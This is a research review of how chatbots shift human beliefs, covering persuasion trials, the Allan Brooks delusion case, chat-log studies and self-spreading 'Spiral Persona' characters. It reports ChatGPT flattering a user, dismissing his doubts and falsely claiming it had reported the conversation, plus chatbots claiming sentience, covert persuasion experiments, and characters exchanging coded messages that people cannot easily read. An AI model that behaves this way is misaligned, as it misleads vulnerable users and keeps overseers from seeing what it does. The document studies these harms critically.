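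*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which a chatbot's effect on moral judgements grew in the two weeks after the conversation. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them and tried to change their ratings. Ratings of acts they had first judged leniently rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that had started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

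These figures are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, arguing for strictness if the first rating was below five and for leniency if it was above. Ratings vary a little from day to day, so someone who gives an unusually low score once will probably give a higher one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them (regression to the mean). The comparison acts included both high and low ratings, so these shifts would largely have cancelled out there. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled the problem out, but a better test would assign the direction of the argument at random. The claim that the effect strengthened is weaker still, since the ratings after two weeks did not differ reliably from those straight after the conversation.

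### Whether other beliefs move as well

People can change their rating of one belief without changing related beliefs. But Costello and colleagues found that people who had heard a chatbot argue for one conspiracy theory became more inclined to believe others it had never mentioned, and people who had heard it argue against one became less inclined. This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing reinforcement.

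A simpler explanation is that one argument moved several beliefs at once, without any of them supporting the others. A chatbot that argues for chemtrails will probably say that officials hide things from the public, which is also a reason to believe many other conspiracy theories. To test between these explanations, researchers would need to change one belief, wait for related beliefs to change, and then discredit the original argument. If the beliefs support one another, the first belief should weaken more slowly in people whose related beliefs had also changed.

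Other results suggest that the change often does not extend to related judgements. In Teng and colleagues' trial, people who had come to judge an act more or less harshly did not consistently change how much punishment they thought it deserved. The overall effect on punishment was modest at first and had disappeared two weeks later. Someone who had adopted a stricter moral outlook would presumably also want stricter punishment, though people may have separate reasons for mercy.

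An AI's effect on people's opinions may not predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real British petitions, and found sizeable effects on what people did. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that larger effects on attitudes did not go with larger effects on behaviour, and that the fact-filled conversations that change opinions best were less effective at getting people to act. Researchers who measure only opinions could therefore misjudge which chatbot is more influential. In the *Nature* study, about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed which party or candidate they said they would vote for, but Rand himself warned that people may not vote as they say they intend to.

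Correcting people's beliefs does not seem to make them better at spotting new falsehoods, either. Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. A chatbot that could search the web then discussed each item with them and argued against wrong answers. Participants were 21% more accurate with this help. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy had not improved by the end of the month, and after practising with the chatbot it was 15.3% lower than at the start. The decline needs confirmation, because participants judged only four new items in each unaided test, but there was no sign that the discussions had taught them a lasting skill.

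### Passing the belief on

An idea spreads beyond the people a chatbot talks to only if some of them repeat it. The only direct evidence on whether they do comes from Costello and colleagues' last experiment, in which 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the chatbot, and said how likely they would be to share it. The posts were hypothetical, to avoid spreading more conspiracy theories.

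After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for the theory had a much smaller effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after people talked to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and about 4 after Gemini, and all three increases could be due to chance. That share fell by 20.8 points after people talked to GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

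Costello and colleagues calculate that debunking changed posts 28 times as much as promotion did. That figure includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to follow its instructions, so it mostly reflects the model's behaviour. Among conversations in which the model complied, the ratio was about three. That is the better estimate of how people respond to the two kinds of argument, and it is still a large difference, given that both kinds changed private belief by about the same amount.

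The most likely reason is that most people don't want to look foolish by sharing something that turns out to be false, so a person who has gone from 50% to 70% sure of a conspiracy theory may reasonably keep quiet about it. The gap was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction. Hearing a good case against the theory seems to have made even these people more careful about what they would say in public.

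The figures also give a rough idea of how hard it would be for such a belief to spread by itself. For every 100 people who heard Claude's case for a theory, about nine more would post in its favour. For the posts to produce 100 new believers, each of those nine people would have to convince about eleven readers. Few ordinary posts convince that many, and the readers would get a short message instead of a patient conversation about their own doubts.

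But nobody read these posts, so the experiment doesn't show how many people they would have persuaded. Friends might be more convincing than strangers, and people may say things to a friend over dinner that they would never post. On the other hand, retellings tend to lose quotations and details, and these conversations seem to be persuasive because of their detail.

### Getting people to reply

Every participant in these trials had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and researchers paid them for their time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on policy, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. People who would never sign up for such a study are certainly harder to keep in a conversation, and they may also be harder to persuade.

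Political campaigns have begun to find out how much harder. Before the American elections of November 2026, several of them used AI to hold text conversations with voters. One firm had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports. That is a little over one conversation for every hundred messages. (The share of voters who replied could be higher, because a campaign may text the same person more than once.)

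If each of those conversations had moved its voter by 12.9 points, as the AI did in the laboratory, the average shift over all the messages would be about 0.15 points. If 14% of that lasted, about 0.02 points would remain after ten months. The real figures are probably lower, because people who reply to a campaign often already support it. Still, 35,000 conversations are many more than a small team of people could hold. Hackenburg and colleagues' canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 in their careers.

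*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if chatbots persuaded better than experts do, their influence should be visible by now, and finds no evidence that it is. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. The 2026 elections fit this view only loosely. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes groups of China-linked accounts that were mostly noticed by one another, and expensive AI-generated adverts against candidates who won. Neither involved conversations with voters. An effect of a fraction of a point would also be invisible in an election that one party won by a landslide.

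### Persuasion in ordinary use

People already reply to the chatbots they use, so a chatbot could slip arguments into conversations about other things. Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave everyone a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

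Eight weeks of subtle argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that the usual trials probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to listen to a political argument.

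His experiment is the most realistic of those described here, but its result reflects both how often the policy came up and how convincing the chatbot was when it did. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may rarely mention economic policy. The comparison between the groups is also slightly uneven, because the open conversation came at the end, while the effect of an argument from the first week had nearly two months to fade.

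Quiet influence may work better when the user has asked about the subject. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues (2026), in *PNAS Nexus*, studied summaries of historical events that a chatbot wrote without being asked to slant them. People who read these summaries expressed somewhat more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia's account. Readers of a history summary have chosen the topic and expect to learn from it, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for a chance to persuade. The two results are compatible, and both effects were small.

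*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a much larger effect in shopping. Participants used a chatbot to choose a book, and the researchers had marked one in five of the books as sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote these books and told participants that it would, 55.5% still picked a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected from random choice. Those who did were at least as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered money instead. Few people have firm preferences among unfamiliar books, so the chatbot had little to overcome.

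Warnings can make AI less persuasive if they tell people that it is trying to persuade them. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study of 1,601 Americans in which labelling a political message as written by AI made no difference to how persuasive it was, although over 90% of readers believed the label. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot persuaded people less if they knew that it was trying to. Readers apparently don't mind that an argument comes from a machine, but they become more careful when they learn that it is meant to persuade them. A chatbot that hides this aim avoids that caution, but in Kalla's experiment this advantage did not make up for having so few chances to make its case.

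Participants in Kalla's trial went about their usual business, and politics came up only incidentally, so the chatbot lacked opportunities to persuade them. Someone who returns to a chatbot every night to discuss one idea gives it those opportunities, but no trial has assigned people to do this.

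## Chat logs and case reports of beliefs that grow in conversation with a chatbot

Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers flatter people for weeks to see whether they lose touch with reality, so the evidence comes from people who had such conversations on their own and kept the logs. Unlike ratings taken before and after a chat, a log records each step by which a belief grew. But people usually share their logs because something went wrong, so the shared logs are not a representative sample.

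### Three weeks with a mathematical theory

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter in Ontario, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over the next three weeks he came to believe he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the world's encryption. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on the whole conversation, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the main events.

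Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the log for the Times, thinks ChatGPT's answers changed here from straightforward to flattering. Brooks and ChatGPT went on to develop a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT suggested applying the theory to encryption and wrote some real programs to do so. They made little progress, but ChatGPT claimed success. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the theory for the Times and found that it mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

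Each claim then supported the next. If the theory broke encryption, banks and governments were in danger, so Brooks had to warn them. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, Canada's federal police and many others. Hardly anyone replied, which made sense to him if his findings were that serious. ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through his curtains before he went out.

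Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time.

| Brooks's doubt | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Did he sound delusional? | Not even remotely. |
| He hadn't finished high school. | Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. |
| Was ChatGPT stuck in a role-play? | No, the discovery was so new that it felt like a dream. |
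| Why did the experts not reply? | The findings were too serious. |
| His brother thought he was manic. | Not everyone was ready to see what Brooks had seen. |

Polanyi thought that a stable belief system has a reserve of explanations for its failures. The Azande got their explanations from a shared tradition, but Brooks could get a new one for any doubt from the chatbot within seconds.

ChatGPT would apparently have reassured Brooks whether or not the theory was true, so its reassurances were much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Like the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model, he mistook a flattering chatbot for an impartial source.

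Brooks had also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that if the theory worked he would be an almost unprecedented genius. The same is true of nearly any impossible discovery, so the reply gave no reason to believe in this one. On 24 May, after another round of experts had ignored him, he asked Gemini more neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, until he could no longer deny that the theory was false. ChatGPT then apologised and told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the log and found that it had not, according to Nolan (2025) in Fortune's Chinese edition.

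Changing to another company's model would probably not have been enough. The Times gave excerpts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply, and both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini was more useful to Brooks himself because he came to it without weeks of earlier agreement and asked a neutral question. (Developers have since replaced these models, so current ones may do better.)

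Specialists disagreed about Brooks's state of mind. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the log, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks had dismissed his brother's warning, but he gave up the theory within about an hour once Gemini disputed it point by point. He seems to have held on to the belief mainly because ChatGPT kept answering his doubts.

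The belief did reach other people. Brooks sent screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic, and one of them, Louis, told the Times he had been a little jealous. But they followed Brooks's daily news of threats and inventions much as they might follow a television series, so their interest may have depended on his.

### What 19 users' logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Brooks also helped to find participants. The researchers kept only logs that showed delusional thinking, which left 391,562 messages between 19 users and chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nine users had developed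 pseudoscientific theories, nine had long discussions about whether the AI was sentient, and one died by suicide.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did in a message. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted each code, and the team counted the messages that scored above a cut-off. To check the model, three people judged each of 560 messages without knowing the model's scores.

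| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages that most human judges confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Explained away counterevidence | 2.7% | None in the sample |

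These shares are averages across users, so each person counts equally, although one of them supplied 31% of all the messages.

The figure for grand significance is probably too high. If people would confirm only 4 in every 13 flagged messages across the logs, the true share would be about 12%, though 13 messages are too few for a good estimate. The judges also found the code hard to apply, and never unanimously agreed that a message fitted it. Even at 12%, roughly one in eight of the replies these users read would fit the code. The figure for sentience is much more reliable.

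The low share of messages in which chatbots explain away counterevidence is a poor measure of how often they do so when it comes up. Brooks and ChatGPT had more than 5,000 exchanges, and the 50 or so reality checks made up about 1% of them. A chatbot that dismissed every objection could still do so in only 1% of its messages. Researchers would need to count how often evidence against the belief came up, and what share of those times the chatbot dismissed it.

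After a test failed, one chatbot said that the idea was not wrong but still in the first phase of verification, which is how Lakatos's scientists protect a core theory. Another user brought articles and accounts from acquaintances that counted against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Anyone who believes that will take further objections as a sign of the danger.

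Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at a similar point. But they compared messages from different users without adjusting for differences between those users. Someone who is in love with a chatbot will probably say so and talk to it for longer, so the messages themselves may not have prolonged the conversations.

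Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other while the user becomes more isolated, and they support this with simulations. To test it in the logs, researchers would need to follow each user over time and see whether the chatbot's stronger claims come before or after the user's.

### Why these logs give no rate of harm

Moore and colleagues chose the logs of 19 users because they showed delusions, so the sample can't show how common such delusions are. The rate could be one user in a thousand or one in ten million. The sample also can't show which messages are dangerous, because that requires a comparison with logs from unharmed users. If chatbots flatter 90% of the people who come to harm and 90% of those who don't, flattery does not distinguish the two groups.

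Other sources give partial counts. Moore and colleagues cite a review of case notes from a large psychiatric service, which identified 38 patients whose use of a chatbot may have harmed them. That count leaves out people who never saw a psychiatrist or never mentioned the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, this would be about 560,000 people. But many of them might have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate might not include people like Brooks, whose therapist didn't consider him psychotic. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has also warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

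About one in three American adults asks chatbots for personal guidance, according to Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026), so even a small added risk would affect many people. To measure that risk, researchers would have to record the beliefs of a representative group of users and of similar non-users, then follow both groups.

### Characters that ask to be shared

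Brooks tried to spread his theory by writing to experts. Other users have posted texts for people to paste into their own chatbots. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes similar chatbot characters that many users reported in 2025. She calls them Spiral Personas, because they return constantly to spirals, recursion and their own awakening. She found them by reading through hundreds of Reddit accounts, and perhaps thousands, without help from AI. The typical course has five stages, though she warns that their order and timing vary:

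1. A character emerges in a user's conversations and claims to have awakened.
2. The user introduces it on Reddit and soon lets it write most of their posts.
3. The two begin a project, such as a forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Many also publish "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots.
4. Users relay long messages between their characters, sometimes in codes that people can't easily read.
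5. Some users lose interest, often after they catch the chatbot in an obvious lie.

Lopez found almost no cases that fitted this pattern before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. She suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. Many people blamed an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not release it until 25 April. She considers psychosis the exception among these users and some of the relationships harmless, but she thinks most of the characters reinforce false beliefs.

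Her survey shows that many people posted similar material, but it cannot show how common the characters are. She searched public forums for a distinctive style, so she would have missed users who kept their character private or whose character talked about something else. She also lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she did not compare these users with others on the same forums.

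Lopez tried a few seeds in a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half of them produced a character of the same kind. This is far from showing that seeds can spread by themselves. To keep spreading, each person who posts a seed must lead at least one other person, on average, to post one too. Suppose half of the people who paste a seed get the character and, to invent a figure, one in ten of those then posts a seed. An average of at least 20 people would have to paste each poster's seed. But if the characters also appear without seeds, they could become common even if seeds rarely spread.

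### The text as the parasite

Lopez calls a character parasitic when it harms its user, and thinks the pattern most likely arose without anyone or anything planning it. Raymond Douglas develops the comparison in *Persona Parasitology*. He argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the character is only a symptom, like a cough. A friendly or sincerely cooperative character could therefore belong to a very harmful pattern. Even a character's distress at the end of a conversation might have become common because it moves users to act.

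Biologists expect a parasite to do less harm when it needs its host to stay healthy. Douglas applies this to the ways a pattern could spread.

| How the pattern spreads | Expected harm to users | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Low | The user has to stay well enough to keep talking. |
| Posts on social media | Higher | The user has to function only long enough to post. |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Highest | The user only has to upload the text. |
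| Messages between AI systems | Unclear | The pattern no longer depends on users. |

He draws four predictions:

- **Different strains.** Characters that keep one user for months should become distinct from those that get people to post.
- **Stable behaviour and changing style.** Features that help the pattern spread, such as seeking continuity or calling for AI rights, should persist. Spirals and alchemical symbols should drift or give way to something else.
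- **Evasion.** If developers train models against the characters, subtler ones should appear within months.
- **Harm at both extremes.** Mild and severe cases should both persist, with fewer in between.

Douglas also says what would count against his view. Selection is weak if the characters still look much alike in late 2026, and the comparison with parasites is not very useful if the same characters spread by several routes. Lopez's cases are already a problem for the comparison, since many of her users combined forums, seeds and manifestos meant for training data. But characters would take time to specialise in one route, and Douglas expects less specialisation if only a few people are involved.

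He acknowledges that the comparison could fail in several ways. Patterns of text can mix freely, unlike the genes of parasites. A language model can reason about how to make a text more persuasive, which speeds up change but makes it less like natural selection. Companies can also replace the host, the language model, within months.

Boudry and Hofhuis would ask for evidence of cultural selection before calling this parasitism. Lopez has evidence of false beliefs and some harm, but neither she nor Douglas has shown that more successful seeds displaced less successful ones.

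### Why the characters might be alike

Language models may produce these themes without any seed. Different models learn from much of the same writing, which includes mysticism, science fiction and stories about machines that become conscious. John David Pressman, who commented on Lopez's post, had collected similar material from older models since at least 2023, long before anyone posted the seeds she describes. He thinks that models use such images as stock phrases to describe how they produce text. AI agents in a 2026 experiment on "mind viruses" also used similar language. The material from older models is good evidence that the themes can arise without copying, but it doesn't explain why so many characters appeared in April 2025.

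Training could explain the timing. Developers adjust chatbots partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* suggests that this could lead a model to steer conversations towards vaguely spiritual talk, because it delights some users. He adds that new cases largely stopped after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, though he gives no count. Such a drop would fit his view, but it would also fit a parasite that depended on GPT-4o as its host. It would count against the idea that a seed can easily establish the character in any model.

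Users may also be looking for this kind of character. Many of the few transcripts Lopez found started with a seed that promised an awakening. She also found characters that opposed the spiral ideas, and these seemed to mirror their users' opinions. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who build on what has already happened in a scene. On this account, the chatbot is role-playing, and the important question is when the user stops treating the role-play as fiction. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

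The user's motive may be ordinary kindness. The commenter nostalgebraist argued that anyone who believed a sentient being needed help might well post strange texts for it. He compared Lopez's description to an account of Christianity that says the Bible spreads by infecting people and never mentions that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions don't make a parasite harmless, and that many users also enjoyed feeling important. Both could be right, since kindness explains why people post and the parasite account describes what happens as a result. But nostalgebraist has a strong point, because nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people share some and ignore others.

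### Data that would decide between the explanations

The main uncertainty is how much information a seed passes on. Douglas notes that the pattern may resemble a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A prion transmits very little information, because the other proteins could already take that shape. Sperber's example of contagious laughter works the same way.

Researchers could test this by writing several seeds with different invented details and pasting each into fresh copies of several models. Each resulting character would write a new seed for the next copy, as in a transmission chain. If the invented details survived, the seeds would be passing on information. If all the chains ended with much the same character, the seeds would only be triggering a tendency the models already had. Some chains should start with equally mystical texts that describe no character,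 to show whether a seed is needed.

To learn what part users play, researchers would need complete, dated logs, including those of people who never posted anything. These would show whether the awakening first appeared in a user's request, a pasted text or an unprompted reply. Shared oddities of wording could show which seeds descend from which, as shared copying errors do for manuscripts. To test whether people share these texts out of kindness, a survey could show people the same text with and without the claim that its author is sentient, and ask whether they would share it.

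Douglas predicts that people whose characters get them to post a lot will fare worse than people in long private relationships with their characters. But people who are already unwell may post more, so comparing the two groups at a single point in time could support his prediction even if posting made no difference. To test it, researchers would have to record each user's health before the character appeared and again later.

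## Population data and simulations of a shared AI source

Most people in the chat logs arrived at their own theories, but hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, which can lead many of them to the same mistake. Suppose each source gets a certain kind of question wrong 10% of the time. If 1,001 people each ask a different source, about 100 will get a wrong answer, and the other 900 can correct them. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, each person still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but their errors are correlated, so there is a 10% chance that all 1,001 will be wrong and nobody will be able to correct the others.

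People also publish text they wrote with a model's help, and developers may train later models on that text and on users' conversations and ratings. Later models could then pick up the earlier model's slant from what looks like independent human opinion.

### How a loop counts the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In their mathematical model, many users estimate some quantity. Each user keeps making measurements, which are noisy but right on average, and tells a central AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports and sends the result to all users, who each combine it with their own measurements.

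The users' one mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent information when it already includes their own reports. They therefore count their evidence twice and report too much confidence. The AI then combines these overconfident reports and sends the result out again.

The strength of the loop is the number of users, times the weight the AI gives each user's report, times the weight each user gives the AI's answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief approaches the truth if the strength is 1 or less, and that nobody's does if it is higher. With 100 users, the strength reaches 1 when both weights are 10%. The table, calculated from their equations, shows how many times the group ends up counting a single measurement.

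| Strength of the loop | Measurement from 10 trips round the loop ago | From 40 trips ago | From 50 trips ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 488 | 1,281 |

Below the threshold, the group counts every old measurement about ten times, so it becomes far too confident, but its average is still unbiased. Above the threshold, the earliest measurements outweigh all later ones. If the earliest ones happen to be off, everyone's beliefs will be too, and new evidence can't correct them. The chains of learners instead end up at whatever their members were already inclined to believe.

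The threshold is less alarming than it looks, because the model assumes that the AI adds up its users' reports. If the AI averaged them instead, giving each of a million users a millionth of the weight, the strength of the loop would equal the weight users give the AI. It would exceed 1 only if they trusted the AI's answer more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The risk therefore depends heavily on how real training weighs users' opinions, which the model doesn't address.

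Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an expert who gave the group a summary of its opinions. On all four subjects, the 100 characters converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. But the researchers had told the characters how far to trust the expert, and nobody introduced new evidence. The same model also played every part, so its own biases could have produced some of the convergence. An expert that ignored the group would make a useful comparison.

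### Users' messages before and after a new version

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use and had a language model list the concepts in the rest. They arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

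Their measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree. For each pair, the researchers divide the size of the whole tree by the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts. They average this ratio over many pairs and convert it to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. In a tree of a million concepts, the diversity would be 1 if every pair met only at the root (a ratio of 1) and 0.5 if every pair met in a branch of 1,000 concepts (a ratio of 1,000).

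The researchers could study three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. They fitted one curve to the diversity of users' messages before each switch and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. This method, a regression kink design, assumes that other influences on the messages change smoothly. At all three switches, the trend in the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts turned downwards.

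The result was less consistent on other measures of diversity. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of the six measures showed no clear decline, and one of those four suggested an increase. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

A change in who used the website could also explain the decline. If a new version attracted programmers and drove away students, the messages would change even if each person wrote as before. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages with their earlier ones, allowing for time, language and other differences. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed (p = 0.07). The six measures describe much the same conversations, so their shared decline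 is weaker evidence than six independent declines would be. A change of users probably doesn't explain the whole decline, but the evidence for an effect on individuals is weak.

The kink has other possible explanations. People may ask about different things because the new version is better at some tasks, or because the switch coincided with something in the news. The loop also requires the new version to have learned from opinions that the old one influenced, which the study doesn't observe. A new version that happened to steer people towards fewer subjects would produce the same kink even if its developer had never trained it on users' messages.

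The study also measures which concepts people mention, and these can become more alike even if people's beliefs do not. For example, if half the users argued for gun control and half against it, their messages would share many concepts. Measured diversity would be high if everyone agreed about everything but discussed a wide range of subjects.

### Posts that change sides

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring opinions. The team, from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, presented the study at a machine learning conference workshop in Seoul (Homeland Security News Wire, *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*). They asked nine models to improve posts that people had written on Twitter while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored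 each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

One person wrote, with a feminist hashtag, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration that standing up for equality made them "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. Some posts ended up on the opposite side of the issue. The table compares Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

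| Subject | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | Luna: against → for | Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these reversals came from a missed joke. One person had mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer, and called climate change a hoax. The rewritten version was an earnest warning about thinning Arctic ice. Few people would publish a post that contradicts their views, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main analysis. The remaining posts still shifted in a consistent direction. Gemma moved them towards the "in favour" side on every subject in the table except atheism, where it moved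 them towards religion.

The classifiers were right about only 82% of the original posts on feminism, and they might also misread a warm, polished tone as support. But when the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, the shifts changed in the expected directions, so the scores must reflect opinion to some extent.

Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most subjects, so these figures may not apply to other current models. LinkedIn has also dropped its feature for improving users' posts, the most prominent service of this kind, after offering it for more than two years.

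### What the network simulation assumes about people

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated what would happen if many people on a social network had a model edit their posts. They used a standard model of social influence, in which each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see in other people's posts. The weight on the starting opinion is that person's stubbornness. The AI changes only the posts that others see, but those posts influence the readers' opinions, and the AI then edits the readers' posts too.

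Suppose the average opinion is 0.4 and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One round of editing then shifts the average post by 0.04. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, a formula in the paper gives the eventual shift in people's beliefs.

| Stubbornness | Eventual shift in average opinion | Compared with one round of editing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.016 | 0.4 times |
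| 30% | 0.076 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 0.189 | 4.7 times |

Whether the network amplifies or dampens the slant therefore depends on how stubborn people are. In the last row, a population that initially leaned against something ends up leaning in favour of it.

The main simulations used a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts and the shifts measured for Gemma. In one set, 60% of users had the AI edit every post. The eventual shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the shift from one round of editing. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided, people weren't stubborn and the AI favoured the minority.

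Earlier experiments on groups support the averaging rule, but the simulated people are unusually compliant. Those who use the AI accept every edit. Their readers take posts at face value, never argue with them, and give them the same weight at the hundredth step as at the first. Real people in the persuasion trials mostly drifted back towards their old opinions on policy within months. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform. Until someone runs one, the editing results are much stronger evidence than the factor of 8.9.

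### Words that spread without a belief

The best evidence that a population has picked up a habit from chatbots is about vocabulary. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both. But speakers often prepare their talks in writing, perhaps with a chatbot.

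Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied unscripted speech. The newest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026. To identify the words ChatGPT prefers, they had it edit texts written by people. They then estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using other words whose popularity had previously followed the same trend.

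The best known of these words is "delve". Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Its use rose by about 30% in podcasts on education and business, and fell slightly in those on sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

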